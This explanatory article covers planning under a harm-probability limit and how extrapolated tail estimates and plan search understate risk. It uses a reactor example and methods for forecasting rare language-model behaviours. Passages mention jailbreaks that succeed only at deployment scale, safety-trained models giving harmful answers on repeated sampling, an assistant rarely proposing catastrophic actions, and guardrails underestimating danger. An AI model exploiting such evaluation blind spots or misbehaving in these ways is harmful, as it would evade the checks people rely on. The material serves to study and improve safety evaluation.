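# Choosing plans by extrapolated harm probabilities: how optimization exploits a wrong tail model, and which checks guard against it

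## Harm probabilities too small to count, and planners that must respect them

Risk-constrained planning means choosing the plan with the highest reward among those whose probability of causing serious harm stays below a fixed limit. For example, suppose a program at a chemical plant schedules each batch in a reactor, setting how fast to feed in the ingredients and when to heat and cool them. Faster schedules make more product per day, but they also release heat faster, which raises the pressure inside the vessel. The vessel bursts above 20 bar. The owners want the most productive schedule that bursts the vessel at most once in a million runs, but they can afford only ten thousand test runs in a reinforced copy of the reactor.

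Each test run records the peak pressure as well as whether there was a burst. A run that peaked at 17 bar came closer to bursting than one that peaked at 11. A number like this, measured on every run, is a *severity score*, and harm means that the score crosses a threshold, here 20 bar. The *harm probability* of a plan is the chance that one execution of it ends in harm. The owners' one in a million is the *harm limit*, the largest harm probability they will accept. The *plan search* is the process, human or automated, that looks for the candidate schedule with the highest reward within that limit, and the schedule it returns is the *selected plan*.

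### The problem as a formula

In symbols, the task is:

maximize R(x) over all plans x in X, subject to p(x) = P(S(x, ξ) > u) ≤ α

Here x is a plan, X is the set of candidate plans, and R(x) is the reward, such as product per day. The Greek letter ξ (xi) stands for everything that differs between two runs of the same plan, such as an impurity in the feed, a sticking valve or a hot afternoon. S(x, ξ) is the severity score of a run, u is the threshold, p(x) is the harm probability, and α is the harm limit, which is 0.000001 for the reactor.

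Operations researchers call the condition on p(x) a chance constraint and have used it since the 1950s. Deo and Murthy (2025), in *The Scaling Behaviors in Achieving High Reliability via Chance-Constrained Optimization*, use the reverse formulation, minimizing a cost, such as that of power stations or ambulances, while requiring that service holds up with probability at least 1 − α. Both formulations involve the same trade-off. *Reinforcement Learning of Risk-Constrained Policies in Markov Decision Processes* (2020) notes that low-risk policies may guarantee little payoff, while high-payoff policies can carry high risk. Where reward rises with risk, the best permitted plan tends to be at or very near the limit, so even a modest underestimate of p(x) can mean that the plan's true risk exceeds it.

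Several planners already take such a limit as an input. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (Ono and Williams, 2014) describes one that accepts instructions such as reaching A by way of B within 30 minutes with a failure probability under 0.001%. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment for Chance-Constrained Collision Avoidance in Uncertain Dynamic Environments* (Mustafa, de Groot and colleagues, 2023) presents a system that runs several planners in parallel while a robot moves, each with a different tolerance for risk. The robot takes the least cautious plan whose assessed collision risk is below the threshold. In *Planning on a (Risk) Budget* (2021), α caps the collision probability of a whole trajectory, so the planner can allocate more of it to some steps than to others. That formulation also assumes that the distribution of the sensor noise is known. The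 reactor's owners have test runs but no known distribution to calculate from.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses commercial rocket launches in the United States, permits a flight only if the probability of a casualty, for any individual member of the public, is at most one in a million per launch (FAA, 2021). Too few rockets will fly to check that limit by counting casualties, so the FAA's *Safety criteria*, in force in August 2026, require a statistically valid analysis whose results agree with past mishaps and tests or err on the side of caution.

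### Why counting fails

The obvious way to estimate p(x) is to run the plan N times and divide the number of harms by N. Suppose the owners use all ten thousand runs on one schedule. The results they can expect depend on its true harm probability as follows.

| True harm probability | Multiple of the harm limit | Expected harms in 10,000 runs | Chance of seeing none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 0.01 | 99% |
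| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 1 | 37% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 0.005% |

A schedule a hundred times over the limit still has more than a one-in-three chance of producing no recorded harm. Counting harms will therefore expose the schedule in the last row and few others.

A record of n independent runs without harm puts an approximate upper limit on the harm probability p. The probability that all n runs end safely is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Any larger p would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time, so 3/n is the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this *rule of three* to fellow surgeons reporting series of operations with no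 deaths, and gave it as valid for n above 30.

For the reactor, the rule gives an upper bound of 3 in 10,000, which is 300 times the harm limit of one in a million. To support that limit, the owners would need three million runs without a burst, or about 4.7 million if one burst occurred. They can pool runs from different schedules only if they assume the schedules are alike. Without that assumption, 10,000 runs spread evenly over 100 schedules give each schedule only 100 runs and an upper bound of 3%.

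The rule gives an upper limit on the harm probability, not an estimate of it. Drug regulators have companies apply it to side effects that never appeared in trials, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that it can suggest a higher frequency than the true one. A planner that used 3/n as the harm probability would reject every schedule in the plant, including the safe ones.

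Deo and Murthy analyzed what happens when an optimizer treats zero observed harms as zero risk. Suppose it has N samples and must keep the violation rate below a limit α that is smaller than 1/N. A plan whose true violation rate p lies between α and 1/N breaks the limit but produces fewer than one violation in the sample on average. The chance of seeing none is about e^(−Np), which is one half when p is 0.7/N and 37% when p is 1/N, and it approaches 1 as p falls. The optimizer therefore often estimates a forbidden plan's risk as zero and accepts it. In a transport problem with N = 1,000, Deo and Murthy found that the solutions fell well short of the target for every α below 1%, which is ten times 1/N. However strict they made the target, the method never reached a solution with a true violation rate below 1/N. They regard this *1/N barrier* as a basic statistical limit that can be overcome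 only by assuming something about the distribution behind the samples.

### Harm limits in AI safety

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) gives the most explicit version of the constraint in AI safety. It proposes AI systems with a quantitative safety guarantee, which three components together produce. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* establishes how far the system satisfies the specification, relative to the world model, and issues an auditable certificate.

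In their formal definition, a policy π turns past observations and actions into a probability distribution over the next action. The world model m gives, for each state and action, one or more probability distributions over what happens next. The specification ψ assigns a value between 0 and 1 to each pair of policy and world model, and the verifier V computes or estimates that value. The system is guaranteed safe if the verifier's result lies in a "permissible set". If ψ's value is the probability of violating the specification and the permissible set runs from 0 to α, this definition becomes the constraint in the reactor problem.

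Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10, with ad hoc testing at level 1. A planner with a harm limit needs level 9, a sound upper bound on the probability of failure. Even this bound holds only relative to the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proved to meet its specification over n steps will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Over a thousand steps, ε would have to be about one in a billion to keep the chance of violating the specification down to one in a million.

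Their discussion of plain testing shows how easily intuition overstates the evidence. They write that if a self-driving car covers a million miles without intervention, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. A million clean miles support that bound with only 63% confidence. At 95% confidence, the rule of three gives an upper bound of three failures per million miles.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency runs a publicly funded programme built on this idea. In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 statement of the programme's aims, Ammann still lists as a possible specification an upper bound on the probability of a harmful outcome, relative to doing nothing. The programme has moved away from its original hope of an international consensus that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper", and now spends more of its money on verification tools.

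Other proposals apply the limit one action at a time. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a guardrail, a separate AI that estimates the probability that a proposed action leads to harm and blocks the action if the estimate crosses a threshold. How well this works depends on how accurate the estimates are. In the simulations of *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), one guardrail used the highest harm probability given by any of a set of plausible theories. When the settings made that set narrow, the guardrail usually underestimated the danger of actions whose true harm probability was one half.

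Developers of language models face this problem before each release, when they have to judge from a small test how a model will behave at a much larger scale. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) contrasts evaluation sets of hundreds or thousands of queries with deployments that handle billions a day. Anthropic's summary of the paper, which has the same title, gives the example of a jailbreak (a prompt written to get round a model's safety training) that fails thousands of times in testing but succeeds after a million attempts in deployment.

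Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how much a short test misses. They gave 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained models, first taking one answer per request and then ten thousand. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests in the short test, and at least one harmful answer to 74% of them in the long test. For Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%. Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B until the researchers had drawn about a thousand answers per request, so a developer choosing between the two on a short test would have picked the wrong model.

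### Where a number below 1/N comes from

Any estimate of a probability too small to count combines data with an assumption, and the methods differ in what they assume. Fault trees, which Dalrymple and colleagues borrow from safety engineering, multiply the probabilities of individual failures. Two redundant components that each fail once in a thousand runs fail together once in a million, provided that the failures are independent. The Alignment Research Center wants to do something similar inside a neural network. Its paper *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* considers an AI engineering assistant that suggests a catastrophic action so rarely that billions of samples might not contain one. If the catastrophe needed twenty internal features to be active at once, each with probability 1/100, the estimate would be 10⁻⁴⁰. That estimate assumes that all twenty features are independent, and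 the group reports that its methods have not yet beaten importance sampling.

Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They draw answers from an altered model that misbehaves more often, then weight each answer by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the altered one. With 500 samples they could estimate probabilities of around one in ten thousand. The weights require the exact probability of each answer under both models, which can be computed for a language model but not for a chemical reactor.

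The reactor does supply ten thousand severity scores. The owners can fit a curve to the highest scores, using extreme value theory (the statistics of maxima) to guide its shape, and extend it past the data to 20 bar. The extended curve is the *fitted tail*. If the highest pressure on record is 17 bar, everything above it is the *extrapolation region*, where only the fitted tail supplies a probability. Jones and colleagues use the same approach. Their score is the probability that a given query draws out the unwanted behaviour, which they can measure even for queries that have so far produced only harmless answers.

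### Sampling noise and structured error

An extrapolated number can be wrong in two ways, through *sampling noise* or through *structured error*. Consider a commuter who times the drive to work on five mornings in August. A lucky run of green lights may pull the average down. This is sampling noise, which comes from having few data. Five other mornings would give a different error, and fifty would mostly remove it. The route also passes a school that is closed in August, so the same drive takes ten minutes longer in September. This is structured error, which comes from something missing or misshapen in the model. Timing more August mornings would not reveal it, because it recurs in every new sample of the same kind. It also depends on the plan, since a route with no school on it has no such error. A commuter who picks the fastest route on the August figures may well pick the one past the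 school.

In the reactor, sampling noise makes the fitted tail vary between batches of tests. Structured error arises if, above 17 bar, the true probability falls more slowly with pressure than the fitted curve does. It can also come from a *hidden failure mode*, a separate way of causing harm that is too rare to appear in the test runs, such as a relief valve that jams only on the hottest schedules. An ordinary confidence interval around the fitted tail covers the noise but not the structured error. Jones and colleagues acknowledge both kinds of weakness in their own forecasts, which vary by chance with the evaluation set because they rest on its ten highest scores. The set may also be too small to show how the extreme tail behaves. Dalrymple and colleagues point out a similar problem with self-driving cars. Human drivers may grow more aggressive around these cars once they are used to them,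 which would invalidate an assessment based on earlier miles.

A planner that picks the best-looking of many plans tends to pick one whose risk is underestimated. This bias is related to what decision analysts call the optimizer's curse. More tests of the same kind reduce the part of the bias that comes from noise, but not the rest.

The owners have four main responses. They can extrapolate anyway and test how well the curve predicts severe outcomes left out of the fit. They can drop the single curve and plan against the *worst-case tail bound*, the highest harm probability among all tails compatible with the data and a stated assumption. They can run a *post-selection check*, which tests the selected plan on evidence that wasn't used to select it. Or they can limit how widely the planner searches, and in some cases refuse to act on a one-in-a-million figure.

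## How a fitted tail is extended, and the errors it makes

The reactor's owners have ten thousand pressure readings, the highest of them 17 bar, and want the probability of a run above 20 bar. The readings alone do not determine how the probability falls between those two pressures. A neural network can fit the readings closely and still give arbitrary estimates beyond them, because it assumes almost nothing about the process that produced the data. Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin (2026) make this point in *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory*, and note that AI weather models predict record-breaking weather less accurately than physical models do. Extreme value theory supplies the missing assumption that, far enough out, the tails of most familiar distributions take one of a small family of shapes. The owners can estimate which one from their high readings.

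### Peaks over threshold

In the standard method, the owners choose a cut-off t and use only the runs whose peak pressure exceeded it. Statisticians call t a threshold, but here that word refers to the bursting pressure u. Suppose the cut-off is 14 bar and 100 of the ten thousand runs exceeded it. Counting works well at this level, so the owners can estimate the probability of exceeding 14 bar as 1 in 100.

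Next they subtract 14 from each of the 100 peaks. To these excesses they fit a *generalized Pareto distribution*, which gives the probability that a run already above the cut-off exceeds it by more than x:

P(S > t + x | S > t) ≈ (1 + γx/σ)^(−1/γ)

The scale σ, in bar, sets how widely the excesses spread, and γ is the *shape parameter*. At γ = 0 the formula turns into e^(−x/σ), the exponential distribution. The usual fitting method, maximum likelihood, chooses the σ and γ that make the observed excesses most probable. Finally the owners extend the curve. They set x to u − t, which is 6 bar, and multiply by the 1 in 100 that they counted:

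p ≈ P(S > t) × (1 + γ(u − t)/σ)^(−1/γ)

The shape parameter γ controls how fast this curve falls in the extrapolation region. With γ = 0, each further σ of pressure divides the probability by e, about 2.7. With a positive γ, the same step divides it by less and less as the pressure rises, until the tail behaves like a power law. With a negative γ, no run can exceed t + σ/|γ|, where the tail ends. *On Distributionally Robust Extreme Value Analysis* (Blanchet and Murthy, 2016) gives the Pareto distribution as an example of positive γ, the exponential and normal distributions as examples of zero γ, and the uniform distribution as an example of negative γ.

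The formula rests on a limit theorem from the 1970s. The theorem applies if the excesses over a cut-off t, divided by a suitable scale σ(t), have a distribution that approaches the generalized Pareto curve for some γ as t rises towards the largest possible score. Statisticians then say that the score lies in that curve's *domain of attraction*. According to Engelke and colleagues, the large majority of well-known distributions meet this condition. Blanchet and Murthy give a test for smooth distributions, which uses the probability of exceeding a level divided by the density at that level. If the derivative of this ratio approaches a number γ at the top of the range, the condition holds with that γ. The owners cannot run this test because it requires the true distribution at pressures they have never observed.

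They also have a cut-off of 14 bar, not a limit, and the theorem doesn't say how high a cut-off has to be. *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis* (Belzile and Davison, 2026) gives the example of the normal distribution, whose limiting shape is exactly zero. It approaches that limit so slowly that fits to normal data give a negative shape at every practical cut-off. The paper's formula gives a shape of about −0.13 at the level that one draw in 100 exceeds, and −0.04 at the level that one in a million exceeds. Suppose someone extends the normal tail from the first level to the second. An exponential curve that matches the tail's scale at the start gives a probability of about 15 in a million at the second level. A generalized Pareto curve that also matches the starting shape gives about 1 in 80 million. The more flexible curve has the larger error here, and it errs in the dangerous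 direction by understating the probability.

A hidden failure mode can also satisfy the theorem's condition. If a relief valve jams in one run in 100,000 and the pressure then shoots up, the far end of the tail consists of jammed-valve runs. The theorem describes that end well, but its description is not yet accurate at 14 bar.

The choice of cut-off trades one kind of error for the other. A high cut-off leaves few excesses and so more sampling noise, while a low one causes structured error by including ordinary runs that need not follow the tail. Belzile and Davison review more than 40 procedures for choosing the cut-off. They want at least 20 or so excesses, and reject always keeping a fixed share of the data because the share should fall as the sample grows. Blanchet and Murthy consider the assumptions behind any such extrapolation difficult or impossible to verify. They repeat an older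 warning that the usual error margins are only lower bounds on the real uncertainty, and use it to motivate a worst-case calculation.

### An error of 0.1 in the shape

Suppose the owners choose an exponential tail, with γ = 0 and σ about 0.65 bar. The bursting pressure of 20 bar is then 9.21 scale units above the cut-off. Since e^(−9.21) is 1 in 10,000, the harm probability is estimated at 1 in 100 × 1 in 10,000, or one in a million. The schedule therefore just meets the harm limit.

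If the scale stays the same and only the shape changes, the curve gives (1 + 0.921)^(−10), or about 0.0015, at γ = +0.1, compared with 0.0001 for the exponential. At γ = −0.1, it gives (1 − 0.921)^10, or about 9 × 10⁻¹².

| Shape parameter | Pressure that one run in 10,000 exceeds | Probability of passing 20 bar | Compared with the exponential fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.2 | 18.9 bar | 5.4 in 100,000 | 54 times higher |
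| +0.1 | 17.8 bar | 1.5 in 100,000 | 15 times higher |
| 0 | 17.0 bar | 1 in 1,000,000 | same |
| −0.1 | 16.4 bar | about 1 in 10 trillion | 10 million times lower |
| −0.2 | 16.0 bar | 0 | tail ends at 17.3 bar |

The pressures in the second column, at the edge of the data, differ by at most 3 bar, but the probabilities at 20 bar range from zero to 54 times the harm limit.

One hundred exceedances are too few to distinguish neighbouring rows. Belzile and Davison give the large-sample variance of the shape estimate, which implies a standard error of (1 + γ)/√k for k exceedances, or about 0.1 when k is 100 and γ is near zero. The record pressure is little help, because even if the exponential tail is exactly right, the highest of 100 exceedances falls between 16.3 and 18.9 bar in nine out of ten batches of tests. That range covers three of the five rows and the edge of a fourth. The owners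 need 400 exceedances, which means 40,000 runs at the same cut-off, to put a shape of 0.1 two standard errors away from zero.

Holding the scale fixed exaggerates the effect of a wrong shape, because errors in the two parameters partly offset each other. The covariance formula in *Robust Estimators in Generalized Pareto Models* (2010) gives a correlation of about −0.7 between the shape and scale estimates when the shape is near zero. A fit that puts the shape 0.1 too low therefore tends to put the scale about 10% too high. With this offset included, a true shape of +0.1 makes harm about nine times more likely than the exponential fit implies, instead of fifteen, and a true shape of −0.1 makes it nearly 8,000 times less likely, instead of ten million.

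Belzile and Davison observed this offsetting in summer rainfall records from Padua from 1878 to 2016. As they moved the cut-off, the maximum-likelihood estimate of the shape varied, while the estimate of the once-in-100-years rainfall stayed nearly constant. But a record of almost 140 years can be expected to contain a once-in-100-years event. The reactor's owners want to estimate a pressure a hundred times rarer than anything their sample can be expected to contain, and that far beyond the data, the offsetting is incomplete.

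Raising the cut-off provides a limited check on the fit. If the generalized Pareto formula holds above 14 bar, it also holds above every higher cut-off with the same γ. Under the exponential fit, the average excess is 0.65 bar at every cut-off. With γ = 0.1 and the same starting scale, it rises from 0.72 bar at a cut-off of 14 to 0.94 bar at a cut-off of 16. But only about five runs exceed 16 bar, and an average of five excesses has a standard error of about 0.3 bar, which is about as large as the difference between the two fits at that cut-off.

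### The Gumbel-tail method

Jones and colleagues avoid estimating the shape by fixing it. Since their raw score p, a query's chance of drawing out the unwanted behaviour, cannot exceed 1, they stretch it onto the whole number line with the transformation

ψ = −log(−log p)

A query with p = 0.001 scores −1.93, one with p = 0.01 scores −1.53, and one with p = 0.5 scores 0.37, so a higher score still means a riskier query.

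They score m test queries and sort them. The i-th highest score gets an estimated survival probability S of i/(m + 1), the share of all queries that would score above it. Through the ten highest scores they fit a least-squares line, log S = aψ + b, with a negative slope a. To find the score that one query in n exceeds, they set S to 1/n and solve for ψ:

Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a

(The formula printed in their paper has the wrong sign on b.) Converting Q back to a probability with e^(−e^(−Q)) gives the elicitation probability of roughly the worst query among n.

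Take a test of 1,000 queries. Suppose the fitted line passes through p = 0.001 at a survival of 1 in 100 and through p = 0.01 at 1 in 1,000. Between those points −log p falls from 6.9 to 4.6, a factor of two thirds. A straight line in ψ means that the same factor applies to every further tenfold step:

| One query in | Elicitation probability p | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.001 | tests |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | tests |
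| 10,000 | 0.046 | line |
| 100,000 | 0.13 | line |
| 1,000,000 | 0.26 | line |

A developer can also use the line in reverse, starting from a success rate and finding the share of queries that exceed it. If harm means a query that succeeds more than half the time, the line gives a share of about 1 in 47 million. This is a harm probability like the reactor's, but per query instead of per run.

A straight line in log S is an exponential tail, so the method amounts to a peaks-over-threshold fit to the transformed score with γ held at zero. This avoids the noise of estimating γ but introduces a systematic error wherever the true tail bends. Jones and colleagues argue loosely for a straight tail. The logarithm of a language model's average loss falls roughly in a straight line as training effort grows on a logarithmic scale. Taking the worst of n queries resembles optimizing for longer, so as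 n grows, the worst query's −log p might fall in the same way. They also cite the theorem that the maximum of many independent draws, suitably rescaled, tends to one of three types of distribution, of which the Gumbel type corresponds to γ = 0. The maximum of normal draws also tends to the Gumbel type, yet the normal distribution's log survival curve bends all the way down. A Gumbel-type tail is therefore well approximated by a straight line only locally, over a range that depends on how far out the line starts.

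Computing p exactly takes little compute when the target is one specific output. But to estimate the probability that an answer contains useful instructions, Jones and colleagues had to sample 100 or 500 answers per query, so the scores carry error. Pere, Avelin and colleagues (2024) show in *On the Impact of Approximation Errors on Extreme Quantile Estimation* that, for heavy tails, the standard results still hold if the largest measurement error in the sample, multiplied by the square root of the number of exceedances, is small relative to the cut-off. Their theorem covers only positive shapes, so it does not apply to a score that the Gumbel-tail method treats as having shape zero.

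### What the forecast error consists of

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, take the Gumbel-tail forecast apart. They fit the line to a test set of M tasks, extend it to a deployment of N tasks, and compare the forecast with the highest score that actually occurs there:

forecast − highest deployment score = rank term + curvature term − occupancy term + remainder

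A positive error means the forecast is too cautious, and a negative error means the worst case is worse than forecast. A negative error is therefore equivalent to understating the probability of reaching a given score. The natural unit for every term is how much the score rises when tasks become e times rarer, which in an exponential tail is σ, or 0.65 bar for the reactor.

| Term | Cause | Effect on the forecast | Effect of more test data |
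|---|---|---|---|
| Rank | chance positions of the top scores | usually too high | shrinks if the extrapolation gets shorter; more scores in the fit reduce its scatter |
| Curvature | a tail that bends at the edge of the data | too high if the tail is lighter than exponential, too low if heavier | shrinks slowly if the limiting shape is zero, otherwise persists |
| Occupancy | a hidden failure mode absent from the tests | too low | none until the mode appears in the tests |
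| Remainder | stronger bends, or bends further out | either | small for smooth tails of limiting shape zero, otherwise can persist |

Only the rank term is pure sampling noise, and its distribution is the same for every model except for its scale. It arises because the method assigns the highest of M scores a survival probability of 1/(M + 1). This value matches the average survival probability at the highest score, but not the average of its logarithm. On the log scale, the highest score lies on average about 0.58 units deeper in the tail than its assigned position, while the tenth highest lies only 0.05 units deeper. The fitted line is therefore too steep, by about a third on average when it uses ten scores.

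The forecast overshoots more the further it extrapolates. On an exactly exponential tail, it exceeds the highest deployment score by an average of 0.79 units when the deployment is ten times the size of the test set, 1.53 units at a hundred times and 2.26 at a thousand times. Schwarzer and Niekum confirmed the calculation with a million simulated forecasts at each ratio. If the reactor's owners forecast the highest pressure in a million runs this way, using data from ten thousand runs, they would overshoot by an average of 1 bar.

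Running more tests reduces this error only if the deployment stays the same size. With ten scores in the fit, a test set of ten million and a deployment of a billion give the same average overshoot, in these units, as a test set of ten thousand and a deployment of a million. The owners could assign the scores slightly different positions, which can remove the average overshoot but not the scatter around it. Fitting the line to more scores usually reduces the scatter, but the line then covers a longer stretch of tail, and any bend in that stretch causes a larger error.

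The curvature term measures this bend. For a generalized Pareto tail, the relative curvature of the score plotted against rarity is exactly γ, so the errors in the +0.1 and −0.1 rows of the reactor table are also curvature errors. When the limiting shape is zero, the curvature term becomes small relative to the rank term as the test set grows, but too slowly to be useful. For a lognormal tail, the relative curvature is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of log M, so to halve it, the owners would need to increase their runs from ten thousand to about 10¹⁶. For a power-law tail, it never vanishes, however large the test set.

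With the occupancy term, the forecast can fail without any warning in the data. If a failure mode has probability ε per task, the chance that the tests miss it and the deployment contains it is

(1 − ε)^M × [1 − (1 − ε)^N]

Suppose the relief valve jams in one run in 100,000, and every jam bursts the vessel. Ten thousand tests have a 90% chance of missing the jam, while a million production runs would contain about ten. If the tests miss it, the fitted tail is the same as if the valve never jammed, even though the true harm probability is at least ten times the limit. By the rule of three, the owners need 300,000 tests for a 95% chance of observing at least one jam. When only one or two jams appear, the forecast becomes erratic, because each rare run among the top ten tilts the whole line. Replacing the straight line with a generalized Pareto curve reduces the curvature error if the fitted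 shape is right, but as Schwarzer and Niekum point out, it does not change the occupancy error when the sample contains no trace of the failure mode.

All of this assumes that the tests and the deployment draw from the same distribution. If they don't, there is a further gap between the two tails. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that this gap can be arbitrarily large for a large enough deployment, however close the two distributions are by common measures of overall similarity. In the reactor example, the reinforced copy might match the production vessel closely on ordinary runs and still differ in the one run in a million that matters.

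### Tails in real conversations

Schwarzer and Niekum also measured these errors on WildChat, a collection of about a million real conversations between users and ChatGPT. They computed several scores for each conversation, some with Qwen3-0.6B, a small open language model, and repeatedly used a sample of 5,000 conversations to forecast the highest score among 50,000. If the tail were exactly exponential, the average error would be the rank term alone, +0.79 units. The average error was +2.46 for toxicity as rated by a classifier, +1.85 for the length of the reply, +0.83 for the average improbability of each token (roughly, each word) under Qwen, and +0.35 for the probability that Qwen's reply opens with an offensive word. When they summed the improbability over the whole reply, the average error was −0.66, but individual forecasts varied widely in both directions.

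For toxicity, length and offensive openings, they attribute the pattern to a ceiling. The scores flatten near a maximum above the top of the small sample, while the fitted line keeps rising. They call this *reverse occupancy* because the test set misses a drop in the tail, whereas an ordinary hidden failure mode would be a bump. They ran the same calculation on a uniform distribution, which has a hard upper limit, and also found a large positive remainder. The explanation fits the signs but is not firmly established, because the split between curvature and remainder changed with the width of the window used to estimate the bend. For reply length, the curvature term went from −4.71 to +2.48 units while the total barely changed.

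As the test set grew from 1,000 to 25,000 conversations, with the deployment kept ten times larger, the average improbability per token drifted towards the value for an exponential tail, while the other scores changed little. Using more of the top scores moved the average error in opposite directions for two of the tails. For reply length, the error went from positive to negative at around 100 scores and reached −1.51 units at 500. For average improbability, it rose from +1.13 units with ten scores to +6.65 with 500.

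The errors were not mostly positive in a closely related test. When Schwarzer and Niekum used WildChat prompts marked as toxic, and took the transformed probability of an offensive first word as the score, the forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried. A developer who had learned from reply lengths that these forecasts tend to overestimate the risk would have been wrong about offensive replies. The reactor's owners have the same problem, because each schedule has its own tail and a correction worked out on one may have the wrong sign for the next.

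## How a search over plans turns tail error into harm

The reactor's owners run only the selected plan, and the search selects it using estimates that contain the fitted tail's errors. So even if the tail is too high for one schedule and too low for the next, the errors don't average out the way they would if the owners ran schedules drawn at random.

### Picking the best of many noisy estimates

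In the simplest case, every error is sampling noise. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, consider someone who estimates the value of several options and takes the one with the highest estimate. Each estimate is unbiased, meaning right on average, but the estimate for the chosen option is still too high on average. If three options have the same true value and the estimates scatter around it with a standard deviation of one, the highest estimate overshoots by 0.85 on average. With ten options, it overshoots by 1.54.

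*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof. Let i be the chosen option and j the truly best one. The estimate for i is at least as high as the estimate for j, or j would have been chosen. The true value of i is at most that of j. So the overshoot of i, meaning its estimate minus its true value, is at least as large as the overshoot of j. Which option is j doesn't depend on the estimates, so its overshoot averages zero, and the overshoot of i must average zero or more.

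The effect weakens slowly as the differences between the options grow. With three options spaced one standard deviation apart, the best option has the highest estimate 73% of the time, but the average overshoot is still 0.54. The overshoot figure comes from Smith and Winkler's (2007) correction to the paper, which originally gave 0.22.

When a planner has a harm limit, this bias appears at the limit. *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates* (2026) points out that a rule comparing estimated costs with a budget will admit strategies whose estimated costs are within the budget but whose true costs exceed it. The problem is worst when reward rises with risk. The schedules far above the limit then make the most product, and any that are admitted pass because the estimate understates their risk.

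To see how much this can matter, suppose the candidates' true harm probabilities are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10,000. Riskier schedules always make more product. Each estimate is typically off by a factor of about three in either direction (the errors are normal on the logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of half a power of ten). The search returns the most productive schedule whose estimated harm probability is at most 1 in a million.

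| Candidate schedules | Median true harm probability of the selected plan |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.75 times the limit |
| 100 | 4 times the limit |
| 1,000 | 12 times the limit |
| 10,000 | 28 times the limit |

The estimates are equally good in every row. Only the number of candidates changes.

With a hundred times as many test runs, the noise falls to about a tenth, and a search over 1,000 schedules typically ends only 15% above the limit. But according to *Smoothed f-Divergence Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2023), the probability of being too optimistic does not vanish as the sample grows.

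Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian remedy, in which the analyst combines each estimate with a prior expectation of what such options are usually worth. This pulls extreme estimates towards the prior expectation. If the prior and the noise model are right, the chosen option is, on average, worth as much as its adjusted estimate. Ben-Haim asks where the necessary probability distributions would come from, and there is no good answer for harm probabilities near one in a million.

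### Errors that recur in every sample

If the factor of three is structured error, a hundred times as many runs would reproduce it and only narrow the confidence interval around the wrong estimate. The search over 1,000 schedules would still end 12 times above the limit.

Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, examine a version of this problem in which an analyst fits a model to past decisions, uses it to find a better policy, and then uses a model again to report how much better the policy is. They found this practice in 53 of 55 papers from one leading journal. The papers that defended it gave four reasons: the model is accurate and stable, the past decisions were random, the model family is rich enough to contain the truth, or the policy was chosen on one half of the data and evaluated on the other.

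Bastani and colleagues built two counterexamples. The first uses a model of the wrong shape, which can fit the past data closely and remain wrong even with unlimited data. The second uses a model family that contains the truth, but applies the usual *regularization*, a penalty that keeps the model from fitting noise. The penalty pulls estimates towards zero where data are sparse. This causes little error on past decisions, but the new policy can concentrate on those sparse regions. In both examples, the reported benefit can be arbitrarily large without being real, and in the regularized one all four defences hold at once. Splitting the data fails because models trained on either half make the same error. When they simulated a refugee-placement problem in which no policy could improve outcomes, the standard method reported gains of around 60%.

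Their analysis also shows that the usual corrections for the curse work when there are a few options and each has its own sample average, because those averages are unbiased. The reactor's owners have an unbiased estimate like this, the share of test runs that ended in a burst, but it is useless for probabilities around one in a million. The fitted tail gives them a usable number, but it relies on an assumption about the tail's shape that can be wrong in the same direction every time.

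The search can exploit such an error only if the error is correlated with reward. It often would be, because precautions against rare events reduce reward on every run, while their benefit almost never appears in a test. Suppose a schedule reserves some cooling capacity that ordinary batches never need. Using that capacity would speed up every batch, so a search based on product per day and ten thousand uneventful pressure readings will favour the schedule without the reserve.

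### The probability of missing a failure mode

How likely are tests to miss a hidden failure mode altogether? Suppose it occurs with probability r in each run, independently of the other runs. One run misses it with probability 1 − r, so all N runs miss it with probability

(1 − r)ᴺ ≈ e^(−Nr)

The rule of three uses the same approximation. The chance of missing the mode depends on Nr, the expected number of times it appears in the tests. Even when Nr is 3, the tests miss the mode 5% of the time.

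In *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, Aguilar Martín (2026) proves this formula for a different kind of test, in which a language model writes a program that simulates a game, and a planner may use the program once it reproduces every move in a sample of random games. Two of the paper's points also apply to the reactor. First, only fresh, independent runs count towards N, so refitting the curve or rechecking old records doesn't increase it. Second, if the sample doesn't contain the mode, models with and without it fit the data equally well, so no analysis of those runs can favour the right one. The owners would need some other reason to suspect the valve, such as an engineer's knowledge of how valves fail.

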